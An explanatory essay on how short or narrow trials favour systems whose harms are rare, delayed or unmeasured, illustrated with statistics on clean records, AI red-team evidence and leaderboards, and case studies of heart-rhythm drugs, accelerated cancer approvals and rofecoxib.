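# How short evaluation windows favor systems whose risks arrive late

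## What a short trial can miss

Organizations usually test new drugs, software, investment strategies or AI systems before adopting them, comparing each with an alternative for a limited time and on a limited number of people or tasks. If a system's benefits appear immediately but its harms appear late or rarely, it tends to look better in such a trial than it turns out to be in use.

The *evaluation window* is the period during which a trial records outcomes before someone makes a decision. The *evaluation horizon* is how long the trial would have to record outcomes for the harms relevant to that decision to appear. *Latency* is the time between using a system and the harm it causes appearing, so a drug taken in January that damages the heart in July has a latency of six months. *Exposure* is the total use that evaluators observe, measured in patient-years, miles, hours or conversations.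 The *hazard rate* is the chance of a harmful event per unit of exposure, and it may change over time.

Total patient-time can be a misleading measure of a trial's ability to detect harm when the hazard rate changes over time. Following 50 patients for a year gives 50 patient-years, and so does following 600 patients for a month. If the hazard rate is constant, the two trials have the same chance of detecting a harm. If it is zero for six months and then climbs, the one-month trial will find no harms. When harms are uncommon, the expected number among N people followed for a time T is about N × ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt, where h(t) is the hazard rate at time t after they start. If the hazard rate is zero until T, the integral is also zero, so the expected number of harms stays at zero however many people the trial recruits.

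A short trial can miss a harm for three reasons. The harm may appear only after the trial ends. It may be so rare that the trial has too little exposure to include a case. The third reason is unrelated to the trial's length or size: the harm may occur during the trial, perhaps often, while the evaluators are measuring something else.

### Two systems and a rare loss

Suppose a company must choose between two systems that do the same work. System A gains 10 on every task but causes a loss of 50,000 once in 10,000 tasks on average. These losses average 5 per task, so A nets 5. System B gains 8 per task and never causes a loss, so it is better by 3 per task. A is an *aggressive system*, one that gains more immediately but causes larger delayed or rare losses.

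The company tries each system on 1,000 tasks. The chance that A completes them without a loss is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. In that case A scores 10,000 against B's 8,000, and the company picks A. In the other 10% of trials, A ends at −40,000 or worse and the company picks B. Over many repetitions, A's average score would be 5,000, which equals its expected score, so the trial is statistically unbiased. But a company runs the trial only once, and about nine in ten companies would get a result that overstates A's expected score.

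| Tasks in the trial | Chance that A shows no loss | Chance that A outscores B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | 1% |

Running more tasks eventually fixes the problem, but the improvement isn't steady. Just short of 25,000 tasks, A outscores B about 8% of the time. Just past that point, A can have one loss and still come out ahead, so the figure jumps to about 29% before falling again.

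People who judge a gamble from a small sample can underestimate its rare losses. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had 50 students sample pairs of gambles as often as they liked before choosing one from each pair to play for real money. The median student stopped after 15 draws. On average across the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had seen it at least as often as expected. The experiment counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and a loss that occurs once in 10,000 tasks is far harder to detect in a small sample.

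Failures that the trial missed then appear in later use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a paper on language models (AI systems that produce text), calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. By this calculation, a company that runs A on 10 million tasks should expect about 1,000 losses.

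### The rule of three

How much does a clean record prove? Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure, and its true failure rate is p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. Take the highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in n.

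Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting zero complications from the new keyhole operations. The approximation works well above about 30 cases, and at 20 it gives 15% where the exact figure is 14%. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series, so a surgeon who had seen none in a small series could not rule out a rate of one in nine.

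After 1,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on System A's loss rate is 3 per 1,000, thirty times the true rate. Losses at that rate would cost 150 per task. The clean trial is therefore compatible with any value for A between −140 and +10 per task, a range much wider than A's lead of 2 over B. For A to beat B, its loss rate would have to be below 1 in 25,000, and establishing that with the same confidence would take 75,000 clean tasks. At its true loss rate, A would complete that many tasks without a loss about once in 1,800 attempts.

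B's record is also clean, so the rule gives it the same bound as A and doesn't help a company choose between them. A cautious company that assumes the worst case for both systems subtracts 150 from each and still picks A. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of a similar problem. People who use upper bounds to be conservative may find that this backfires when they use the bounds to make a decision. The paper recommends starting from everything already known about the risk. In the example, the trial provides no evidence about which system is safer, so the company would have to use what it knows about how A works, for instance that it skips a check that B performs.

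Red-team evaluations are tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behavior from an AI model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures how strongly a clean result supports safety by dividing the probability that a dangerous system would produce it by the probability that an acceptable one would. The further this ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence of safety. If the company is unsure whether A has its rare loss or no losses at all, 1,000 clean tasks give a ratio of 0.90. A company that began at even odds would lower its estimate that A has the rare loss from 50% to 47.5%. With the size of the test fixed, the ratio approaches 1 as the harm gets rarer, so clean results provide the least evidence about the rarest harms, which may also be the most severe.

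All of this assumes independent trials, but test prompts for AI models often come from shared templates, which makes failures cluster. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand prompts provide about as much information as 294 independent ones.

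### Harm that arrives after the window closes

If A's losses instead appear six months after the tasks that cause them, while the company books each gain as soon as the task is finished, a one-month trial is certain to show no losses from A, whether it covers 1,000 tasks or 10 million. In the larger trial, the completed tasks will eventually cause about 1,000 losses, but none will have appeared when the company makes its decision. If anything, the extra users do harm, because they make the company more confident in a figure of 10 per task, which is double the true one.

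When losses arrive late, the company is late to discover the problem and late to correct it. If it puts A to work on a million tasks a month, the first losses from that work appear six months in. By then A has done six million tasks and caused about 600 losses, most of which have yet to arrive. Switching to B at that point keeps A from causing more losses, but the company will still incur those 600.

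A larger sample doesn't help if every loss appears after the same delay and the trial ends sooner, but real delays vary. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six months, about 15% of losses would appear within a month of the task that caused them, and a very large trial could catch some of these. A larger trial can therefore give early warning of a late harm if early cases exist and someone recognizes them.

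Drug regulators plan separately for rare harms and late ones. The FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline the agency shares with regulators in Europe and Japan, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life. Under it, regulators expect about 1,500 people to take the drug in all, and they usually consider it enough for 300 to 600 of them to take it for six months and 100 for a year. They do not expect such a program to characterize harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. The 100 patients take the drug for a year because some serious harms may begin only after six months.

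The rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of a harm that never appears among 1,500 people. The bound rises to between 0.5% and 1% for the six-month patients and to 3%, the guideline's own figure, for the 100 year-long patients, so the evidence is weaker for harms that take longer to appear. A harm that affects 1 patient in 100, always in the second half of the year, would have a 37% chance of affecting no one in the year-long group. The FDA guideline justifies this design on the ground that most adverse drug events first occur, and are most frequent, in the first few months. That is a good reason for a short window where it holds, but it is an assumption about hazard rates, and the guideline concedes that information on how harms relate to the length of treatment was incomplete.

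### Harm that nobody counts

Suppose instead that A's losses occur immediately but appear in another department's accounts, and the evaluators record only the gains. A then wins every trial, no matter how long or large. In medicine, this mistake usually involves a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement used in place of the outcome that matters.

When evaluators measure the wrong thing, it is often because the right thing is too slow or too noisy to measure. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight large A/B tests, experiments that assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare them. The median test had 2.4 million users, but running the tests for any practical length of time would not have given them enough statistical power to judge revenue per user or the share of users who bought something. A team in that position will be tempted to judge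 by clicks, which are plentiful but may favor the worse version.

After a trial misses a harm, a rough check can distinguish the three failures. If testing ten times as many users in the same window would probably have exposed the harm, it was rare. If following the same users for ten times as long would probably have exposed it, but adding users would not, it was late. If neither change would have helped, the trial measured the wrong outcome. Some harms involve more than one of these problems. For example, a harm that is both late and rare needs a trial that is both longer and larger.

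### Choosing the best of many

Developers often compare dozens of candidates and keep the one with the highest score. This tends to bias the winning score upward, even when no candidate has a hidden loss. Every score partly reflects luck, and the top score probably reflects more good luck than most. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option should on average do worse than estimated, even if every estimate was unbiased before the choice. They recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which usually means moving extreme scores toward what seemed plausible beforehand.

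In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is well within the margins of error, which were about 20 points either way, so a developer who can test privately and publish only the better score can benefit from chance. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the lead-up to its Llama 4 release. Meta therefore had the opportunity to benefit in this way, but the researchers did not have the variants' scores and could not measure the actual gain.

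When a trial misses losses, picking the top scorer can lead a company to choose the wrong kind of system as well as overestimate its score. In a trial of 20,000 tasks, a single System A has only a 13.5% chance of finishing without a loss, so the company usually chooses B. If ten variants of A compete against B, each with the same loss rate and with losses that occur independently, the chance that at least one variant finishes without a loss is 1 − (1 − 0.135)^10, or about 77%. That variant outscores B, so the company chooses the worse kind of system about 77% of the time, even though the same trial would have been adequate for one candidate.

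A model by the organization theorist James March supports a similar conclusion. In March (1991), *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, each organization's performance is drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, and only the best performer wins. Against one rival, a higher average always helps and variability makes no difference. Variability matters more as the number of rivals grows, because coming last is no worse than coming second, and in the limit of infinitely many rivals the average "becomes irrelevant". Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, point out that this gives competitors with poor averages a reason to take excessive risks, since they could not finish first otherwise. Unlike the risk-takers in March's model, System A has an unremarkable best result of 10 per task. It wins because its bad results don't appear during the trial.

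### When the bias runs the other way

Short trials favor systems whose gains arrive during the trial and whose drawbacks arrive later. When the drawbacks come first, short trials favor caution, sometimes too much. Suppose System C gains only 2 per task for three months, while its users learn it, and 12 per task from then on. In a one-month trial, C loses to B by 2 per task to 8. At a steady volume of work, C's total gain passes B's halfway through the eighth month. *Reliability growth*, the fall in a system's failure rate as testing finds faults and engineers fix them, has a similar effect, because an early trial tests the system when its failure rate is highest.

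Short trials undervalue rare benefits as well as delayed ones. In the gambling experiment, Hertwig and colleagues found that students chose the gamble with a rare prize 23% of the time when they had seen the prize less often than expected, and 58% of the time when they had seen it at least as often as expected. According to March, organizations that learn from results drift toward refining old possibilities for the same reason, because the returns from exploring new ones are less certain and come later.

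A wrong rejection can also outlast a wrong adoption. The company that adopts A keeps using it and will eventually discover the losses if someone traces them to A, but the company that rejects C stops collecting the evidence that would have changed its mind. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect and show that learning from success is biased against both risky and novel alternatives, which may look worse at first than they are. Slower or less precise learning reduces this bias, but it also means staying longer with alternatives that are poor in both the short and the long run.

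## Heart-rhythm drugs and the surrogate endpoint

Many people who survive a heart attack later have ventricular premature beats, extra heartbeats that begin too early in the heart's lower chambers. In the 1980s doctors had two reasons to expect that suppressing these beats would save lives. The first was that survivors who had short runs of them more than a week after the attack faced twice the risk of sudden cardiac death, according to earlier data cited in Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I*. The second was a plausible mechanism. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping.

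Drugs that suppressed the beats already existed. The FDA approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, early safety data had linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease.

Doctors could count extra heartbeats with a portable recorder, but testing whether a drug prevented deaths would take hundreds of patients and many months. That made the count an attractive surrogate endpoint. Nobody knew whether lowering it prevented deaths, so the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out.

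### The trial

CAST began in 1987 and tested the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the trial enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six premature beats an hour. Their average age was 61, and 82% were men. The investigators excluded anyone whose arrhythmia caused fainting, so the participants had mild symptoms or none.

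The first phase was open-label, so patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. Doctors looked for a drug that suppressed the patient's extra beats, and only patients who responded went on to the second phase. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the first phase and 1,727 (75%) had responded. In the second phase, the investigators randomly assigned the responders to an active drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

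This design favored the drugs. If suppressing extra beats prevented sudden death, the benefit should have been easiest to see in people whose extra beats the drugs were known to suppress. The randomized comparison also excluded anyone who died during the open-label phase.

On April 11, 1989, the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data and was surprised by the results, according to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that over an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests together numbered 33 in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped giving both drugs and continued the trial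 with moricizine.

The final results for the two drugs, published in 1991, were similar. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated for ten months. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mainly shock after a new heart attack, also killed more patients on the drugs (17 against 5).

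Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and nonfatal rhythm disturbances were about as common on placebo as on the drugs, so they did not reveal the drugs' danger. Researchers who recorded extra heartbeats and ordinary side effects, but had too few patients to compare deaths, would probably have concluded that the drugs worked and were safe.

### What a one-month trial would have found

Suppose someone had tested encainide and flecainide for one month, with 100 patients on the drugs and 100 on placebo. Assume that the death rate in each group was constant and matched the 1989 results. The monthly rates are then:

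- Drugs: −ln(1 − 56/730) / 10 ≈ 0.0080
- Placebo: −ln(1 − 22/725) / 10 ≈ 0.0031

The expected number of deaths would be 0.8 in the drug group and 0.3 in the placebo group. About a third of such trials would have no deaths, and in about 55% of them the drug group would have no more deaths than the placebo group. The effect on extra beats would be obvious, though. If the drugs worked as often as they did in CAST's open-label phase, they would suppress the beats in about 75 of the 100 treated patients.

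To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in deaths at the usual 5% significance level, a one-month trial would need about 3,600 patients in each group, and a ten-month trial would need about 365. Both come to roughly 3,600 patient-months per group, as expected with a constant hazard rate.

Assuming a constant rate looks roughly reasonable for these two drugs. It implies that 91% of treated patients and 96% of placebo patients would be alive after a year, and the American College of Cardiology gives 90% and 95%. The rate could still have changed within the year.

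### Moricizine and the first two weeks

The investigators changed the protocol before continuing with moricizine in a trial called CAST-II. They wanted patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias (Greene, Roden and colleagues, 1992, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*), so they recruited people within 90 days of a heart attack whose hearts pumped out no more than 40% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. They also added a placebo group to the early phase, in which doctors adjusted the dose, and kept patients and doctors from knowing who was taking the drug.

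The investigators stopped the trial early because patients on moricizine died of heart problems at an excessive rate during their first two weeks on the drug, and because they saw little chance that it would improve long-term survival. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo during the long-term phase, a difference that chance could easily explain.

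In the first CAST, all patients took an active drug before randomization, so there was no placebo group to compare with during the first days of treatment. The investigators could therefore have missed an early harm like moricizine's, however long they followed the patients afterward. An evaluation has to cover the start of treatment as well as continue long enough to detect later harms.

### What makes a surrogate valid

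The statistician Ross Prentice published a formal test for surrogates in 1989, the same year as CAST's first results. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, calls an outcome a valid surrogate if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. To make this usable, let λ(t) be the death rate at time t, S the patient's surrogate measurements up to that time, and x the treatment. The main condition is:

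λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

Once you know a patient's surrogate history, learning which treatment they received should not change your estimate of their risk of death. The surrogate must also predict death, so the risk given the surrogate history, λ(t | S), must differ from the overall risk, λ(t). Prentice adds a condition to exclude cases where a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly, leaving average risk unchanged.

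Suppose that patients with few extra beats die at rate a, that patients with many die at a higher rate b, and that Prentice's main condition holds. The death rate in each group of the trial is then a weighted average of a and b. The drug group has more patients with few extra beats, so its death rate must be lower. In CAST, the drug group's death rate was about two and a half times the placebo group's. Either the drugs changed the risk of death in some way other than by reducing extra beats, or having fewer extra beats did not mean a lower risk in these patients.

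Whether a surrogate meets the condition also depends on the treatment. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. A surrogate that worked for one drug may therefore fail for the next, particularly if the new drug works differently.

### How a better surrogate can go with more deaths

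*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the heart-rhythm drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

For example, suppose untreated patients with many extra heartbeats die at 4% a year and those with few die at 2%. A drug suppresses the extra beats in 80% of the patients who have many. If suppression lowered their risk to that of patients with few extra beats, the group's death rate would fall from 4% to 2.4%. But if the drug also adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk by some other route, the group's death rate rises to 7.4%. Treated patients whose extra beats were suppressed die at 7% and the rest at 9%, so a researcher who looked only at the treated group would still find that patients with fewer extra beats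 were less likely to die.

The problem may be worse if the benefit and the harm grow together. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that when the risk of lethal toxicity rises in proportion to the benefit that comes through the surrogate, a larger improvement in the surrogate might bring no gain in survival. The dose that improves the surrogate most could then be a more dangerous one.

A surrogate can also fail because it is a sign of the disease rather than a cause of death. If extra beats mostly indicate a badly damaged heart, suppressing them leaves the damage in place. That would explain why a drug didn't improve survival, but CAST's drugs increased deaths, so they must have done harm themselves. The investigators reported in 1991 that the mechanism was still unknown.

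### Was the window or the endpoint at fault?

The main fault was the endpoint, because a trial that counted only extra beats would have favored encainide and flecainide however many patients it enrolled and however long it ran. Little evidence suggests that the harm came late. Moricizine's excess deaths came within two weeks, and the deaths on encainide and flecainide are roughly consistent with a constant rate from the start of the randomized phase.

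Rarity was a secondary problem, and the choice of endpoint makes it worse. Prentice notes that researchers choose surrogates largely to make trials smaller or shorter. A trial just large enough to show an effect on the surrogate will usually be too small to compare deaths, so researchers may learn almost nothing from the deaths even if they record every one. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial planners, now asks them to comment on whether a trial that uses a surrogate has enough patients and follow-up to capture harms. In one of its example protocols, the investigators acknowledge that 200 infants may be too few to reveal a difference in an antibiotic's side effects.

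A short window can act as a surrogate. Prentice considers a trial that uses deaths in the first two years in place of deaths overall. This is valid only if death rates after two years do not depend on the treatment. Anyone who adopts a system based on a short trial makes the same assumption about what happens after the trial ends.

### The case for surrogates

Waiting for a trial to measure deaths can also harm patients, because those who could benefit from a good drug go without it. Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukemia, is probably the best example of a drug for which a surrogate endpoint saved time. In this blood cancer, two chromosomes swap pieces and create an enzyme that is always switched on, and imatinib blocks that enzyme.

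The FDA (2001) approved imatinib after a review of less than three months, based on three studies with about 1,000 patients in total. The studies showed that the drug sharply reduced the number of cancerous cells in patients' blood and bone marrow. The agency's acting commissioner said that the long-term benefits were unknown and that further studies had to establish whether patients lived longer.

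*From fatal disease to functional cure* (Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues, 2026), a review with one author from imatinib's manufacturer, reports that 83.3% of the patients assigned to imatinib in the drug's main randomized trial were alive after ten years. Before drugs of this kind, roughly 10% to 20% of patients on conventional chemotherapy survived that long.

The randomized comparison of survival shows a much smaller effect. In the control group, which started on an older treatment, 78.8% of patients were still alive after ten years. Hochhaus and colleagues attribute the small difference mainly to crossover. The early results for imatinib were so good that most control patients switched to it, after a median of nine months. Judging the drug only by the 4.5-percentage-point difference in survival between the two groups would badly underestimate it.

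Chronic myeloid leukemia also had a surrogate that failed. The older drugs busulfan and hydroxyurea controlled patients' blood counts but did not stop the disease from progressing. Imatinib acts on what drives the cancer, and its early trials measured the cancerous cells themselves. By then, experiments in mice had already shown that the abnormal gene could cause leukemia on its own. Doctors had no comparable evidence that extra heartbeats caused the deaths of heart-attack survivors.

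### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

Imatinib reached patients through accelerated approval, a program the FDA created in 1992 for serious diseases. The agency can approve a drug if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the manufacturer or the agency may withdraw the approval. Each approval covers a particular use, so one drug can have several.

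Three recent studies checked how often these cancer drugs later helped patients live longer or better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, 2024) looked at approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, 2025) studied the approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, 2025) combined trial results with data on patients in Medicare, the US insurance program for people aged 65 and over.

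| Study | Accelerated approvals examined | Later evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46, granted 2013–2017 | 20 (43%) improved survival or quality of life |
| Tibau and colleagues | 102, granted 1992–2022 and later converted | 34 (33%) improved survival; 14 of the 35 with quality-of-life results improved it |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, granted 2012–2020 | 27 (30%) improved survival |

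Of the 90 approvals, Naci and colleagues found that the drug improved survival in 27, found evidence of no survival benefit in 30, and could not tell for the other 33, often because the trial had no comparison group or too few patients had died. The last row therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the approvals failed. Among the 57 with a known result, 47% improved survival.

*Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*, published by the industry publication BioCentury, objects strongly to the 2024 study. It argues that failing to show longer survival does not prove that a drug doesn't lengthen life. Crossover can hide a real benefit, as it did with imatinib, and some patients refuse to join a trial in which they might not get a promising drug. Survival in newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, has risen from about two years to ten, so a trial that waited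 for deaths could take a decade. An FDA spokesperson, quoted in BioSpace's *AACR*, said that the "overwhelming majority" of products had shown clinical benefit in confirmatory trials.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as a benefit. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the FDA converted 19 of 48 approvals because patients lived longer and 21 because of progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. BioCentury considers this a meaningful outcome in its own right, and for some patients it surely is. But if the question is whether patients live longer, a confirmatory trial that measures tumor growth may only replace one surrogate with another, and running it for longer would not fix that.

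Observational data are more favorable. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported better outcomes with most of the drugs studied than with existing treatments. Most of the researchers work for the drug company Genentech. Doctors chose who received each drug, so differences between the patients could explain some of the improvement.

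Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave Medicare patients 76,164 additional years of life, with three approvals accounting for 68% of the total. They also estimate that four approvals reduced patients' years of life, but some of those losses may be due to chance because the model used survival results whether or not they were statistically significant. Drugs that failed therefore usually did so by not lengthening life, rather than by shortening it as encainide and flecainide did.

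Drugs that fail also tend to stay in the provisional stage longer. Naci and colleagues found that breast cancer approvals took an average of 36.4 months to be converted or withdrawn when the drug had no survival benefit, compared with 16.3 months when it had one. In 2020, 17,455 Medicare patients received accelerated-approval drugs that had no survival benefit, and 9,517 received drugs that had one. Patients can therefore spend most of their treatment time on drugs that don't work, even if half of all provisional approvals are good.

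Starting the confirmatory trial earlier may shorten that stage. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already under way at approval and 5.6 years when it was not. Companies may start trials sooner for their most promising drugs, so the early start may not explain the whole difference. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

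## Rofecoxib and how long drugs are tested

Merck sold rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, as Vioxx from 1999 until September 2004, when a three-year trial found that it nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events. The approval trials had recorded such events directly instead of relying on a surrogate measure, but they showed no excess. Merck later argued that the added risk began only after 18 months of use, too late for a short trial to detect. Critics thought the risk was present from the start and that the early data contained too few events to reveal it.

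Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two forms of an enzyme, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach. Rofecoxib selectively blocks COX-2, so Merck expected it to relieve pain as well as the older drugs while doing less damage to the stomach.

### The approval trials

Psaty (2004) told the US Senate that six weeks and a few hundred patients are enough to show that a drug relieves arthritis pain, but that measuring its effect on heart attacks often takes several years and thousands of patients. Researchers compared rofecoxib's pain relief with ibuprofen's over six weeks and diclofenac's over six months, according to *Rofecoxib Tablets and Oral Suspension*.

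Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) describes the heart data the company submitted in 1998. The data covered about 5,400 patients in eight trials. The relative risk of a serious clotting event with rofecoxib, compared with older painkillers, was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.67). The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999.

That interval appears to exclude a doubling of risk, but only relative to ibuprofen, diclofenac and nabumetone. If those drugs also cause clots, a ratio near 1 is weak evidence that rofecoxib is safe. Merck's data comparing rofecoxib with placebo were more limited.

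Merck also had a reason to suspect that rofecoxib could cause clots. Several months before the last approval trials ended, researchers found through laboratory measurements that rofecoxib lowered the body's production of prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and keeps blood cells called platelets from clumping. The drug did not lower thromboxane, which has the opposite effects. They suggested that this imbalance could promote clotting.

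### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Merck's next large trial, VIGOR, was designed to measure stomach damage. It assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to rofecoxib at twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. The median patient took the assigned drug for nine months. The rate of ulcers, bleeds and perforations was 2.08 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib, compared with 4.49 on naproxen. But 45 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed clotting event, compared with 19 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.38 (1.39 to 4.00). The groups began to differ after about one month, and the relative risk did not vary significantly over time.

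Merck explained the difference by arguing that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 58% of clotting events. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show how much of the difference came from naproxen preventing clots and how much from rofecoxib causing them.

Two placebo-controlled trials in elderly patients seemed to support Merck. According to the 2003 US label, *Vioxx PI*, 21 patients on rofecoxib had serious clotting events, against 35 on placebo, over a median of about 14 months. But more patients died from such events on rofecoxib (8 against 3). The published VIGOR article appears to have been incomplete. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reported that four and a half months before publication, at least two of the article's authors knew of 20 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib.

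### APPROVe and the 18-month claim

APPROVe, the trial that ended rofecoxib's sales, tested whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps. The investigators randomly assigned 2,586 people to a standard dose of rofecoxib or a placebo for three years. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported confirmed clotting events in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). The trial stopped about two months early, on September 30, 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug the same day.

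Bresalier and colleagues also split the results at 18 months:

| Period | Events on rofecoxib | Events on placebo | Rofecoxib rate per 100 patient-years | Placebo rate per 100 patient-years | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 | 20 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 | 6 | 1.71 | 0.38 | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |

The article stated that the increased risk "became apparent after 18 months". Merck, which faced thousands of lawsuits, relied on this in court to argue that short-term use was safe (Prakash, 2006, *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction*).

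The claim matters for trial design too, because a larger one-year trial could have found the harm only if it began within that year.

Most of the change in relative risk came from the placebo group, whose event rate fell by two-thirds between the two periods, while the rate on rofecoxib rose by 29%. Chance probably explains much of the fall, since the placebo group had only six events in the second period and there is no obvious reason for its risk to drop so much as participants got older.

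### The error in the statistical test

The investigators had tested whether the relative risk changed over time. Their model can be written as

relative risk at time t = exp(β + γ × g(t))

where γ is zero if the relative risk is constant. The plan was to use the logarithm of time for g(t), but the published test used time itself. On a logarithmic scale, the step from month 1 to month 2 counts as much as the step from month 18 to month 36. On a linear scale the later step counts 18 times as much, so the test responds more strongly to a gap that opens late.

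The P value was 0.01 with linear time, which seemed to confirm a change, but 0.07 with the planned logarithm, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In June 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction that removed the statements about risk increasing after 18 months (quoted in Errors and Omissions, *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine*, 2006).

Some reports went further than the correction. CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw* reported that the risk had been elevated throughout treatment. A P value of 0.07 doesn't show that. It means that the evidence for a change fell short of the threshold, and a test based on 72 events could easily miss a real change. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's statistical consultant made the more careful claim that nobody could conclude from the data that a course shorter than 18 months was safe.

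Comparing the two halves of the trial directly gives a P value of about 0.02. But the investigators chose the 18-month split after looking at the curves, and a split chosen that way tends to exaggerate any change.

### How an early harm can look late

Suppose rofecoxib raised the risk from the first day, and each group's event rate stayed at its three-year average. In the first six months, you would expect about nine events on rofecoxib and five on placebo. In roughly one in six six-month trials like this, the placebo group would have at least as many events as the rofecoxib group.

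By 18 months, the expected numbers of events are 25 and 14. The expected difference between the rates is 0.72 events per 100 patient-years, about the same as its 95% margin of error. A harm present from the start would therefore, on average, only just reach statistical significance at 18 months. The gap in total events grows in proportion to time, while random variation grows roughly with the square root of time, so the curves for the two groups tend to look similar at first and separate later.

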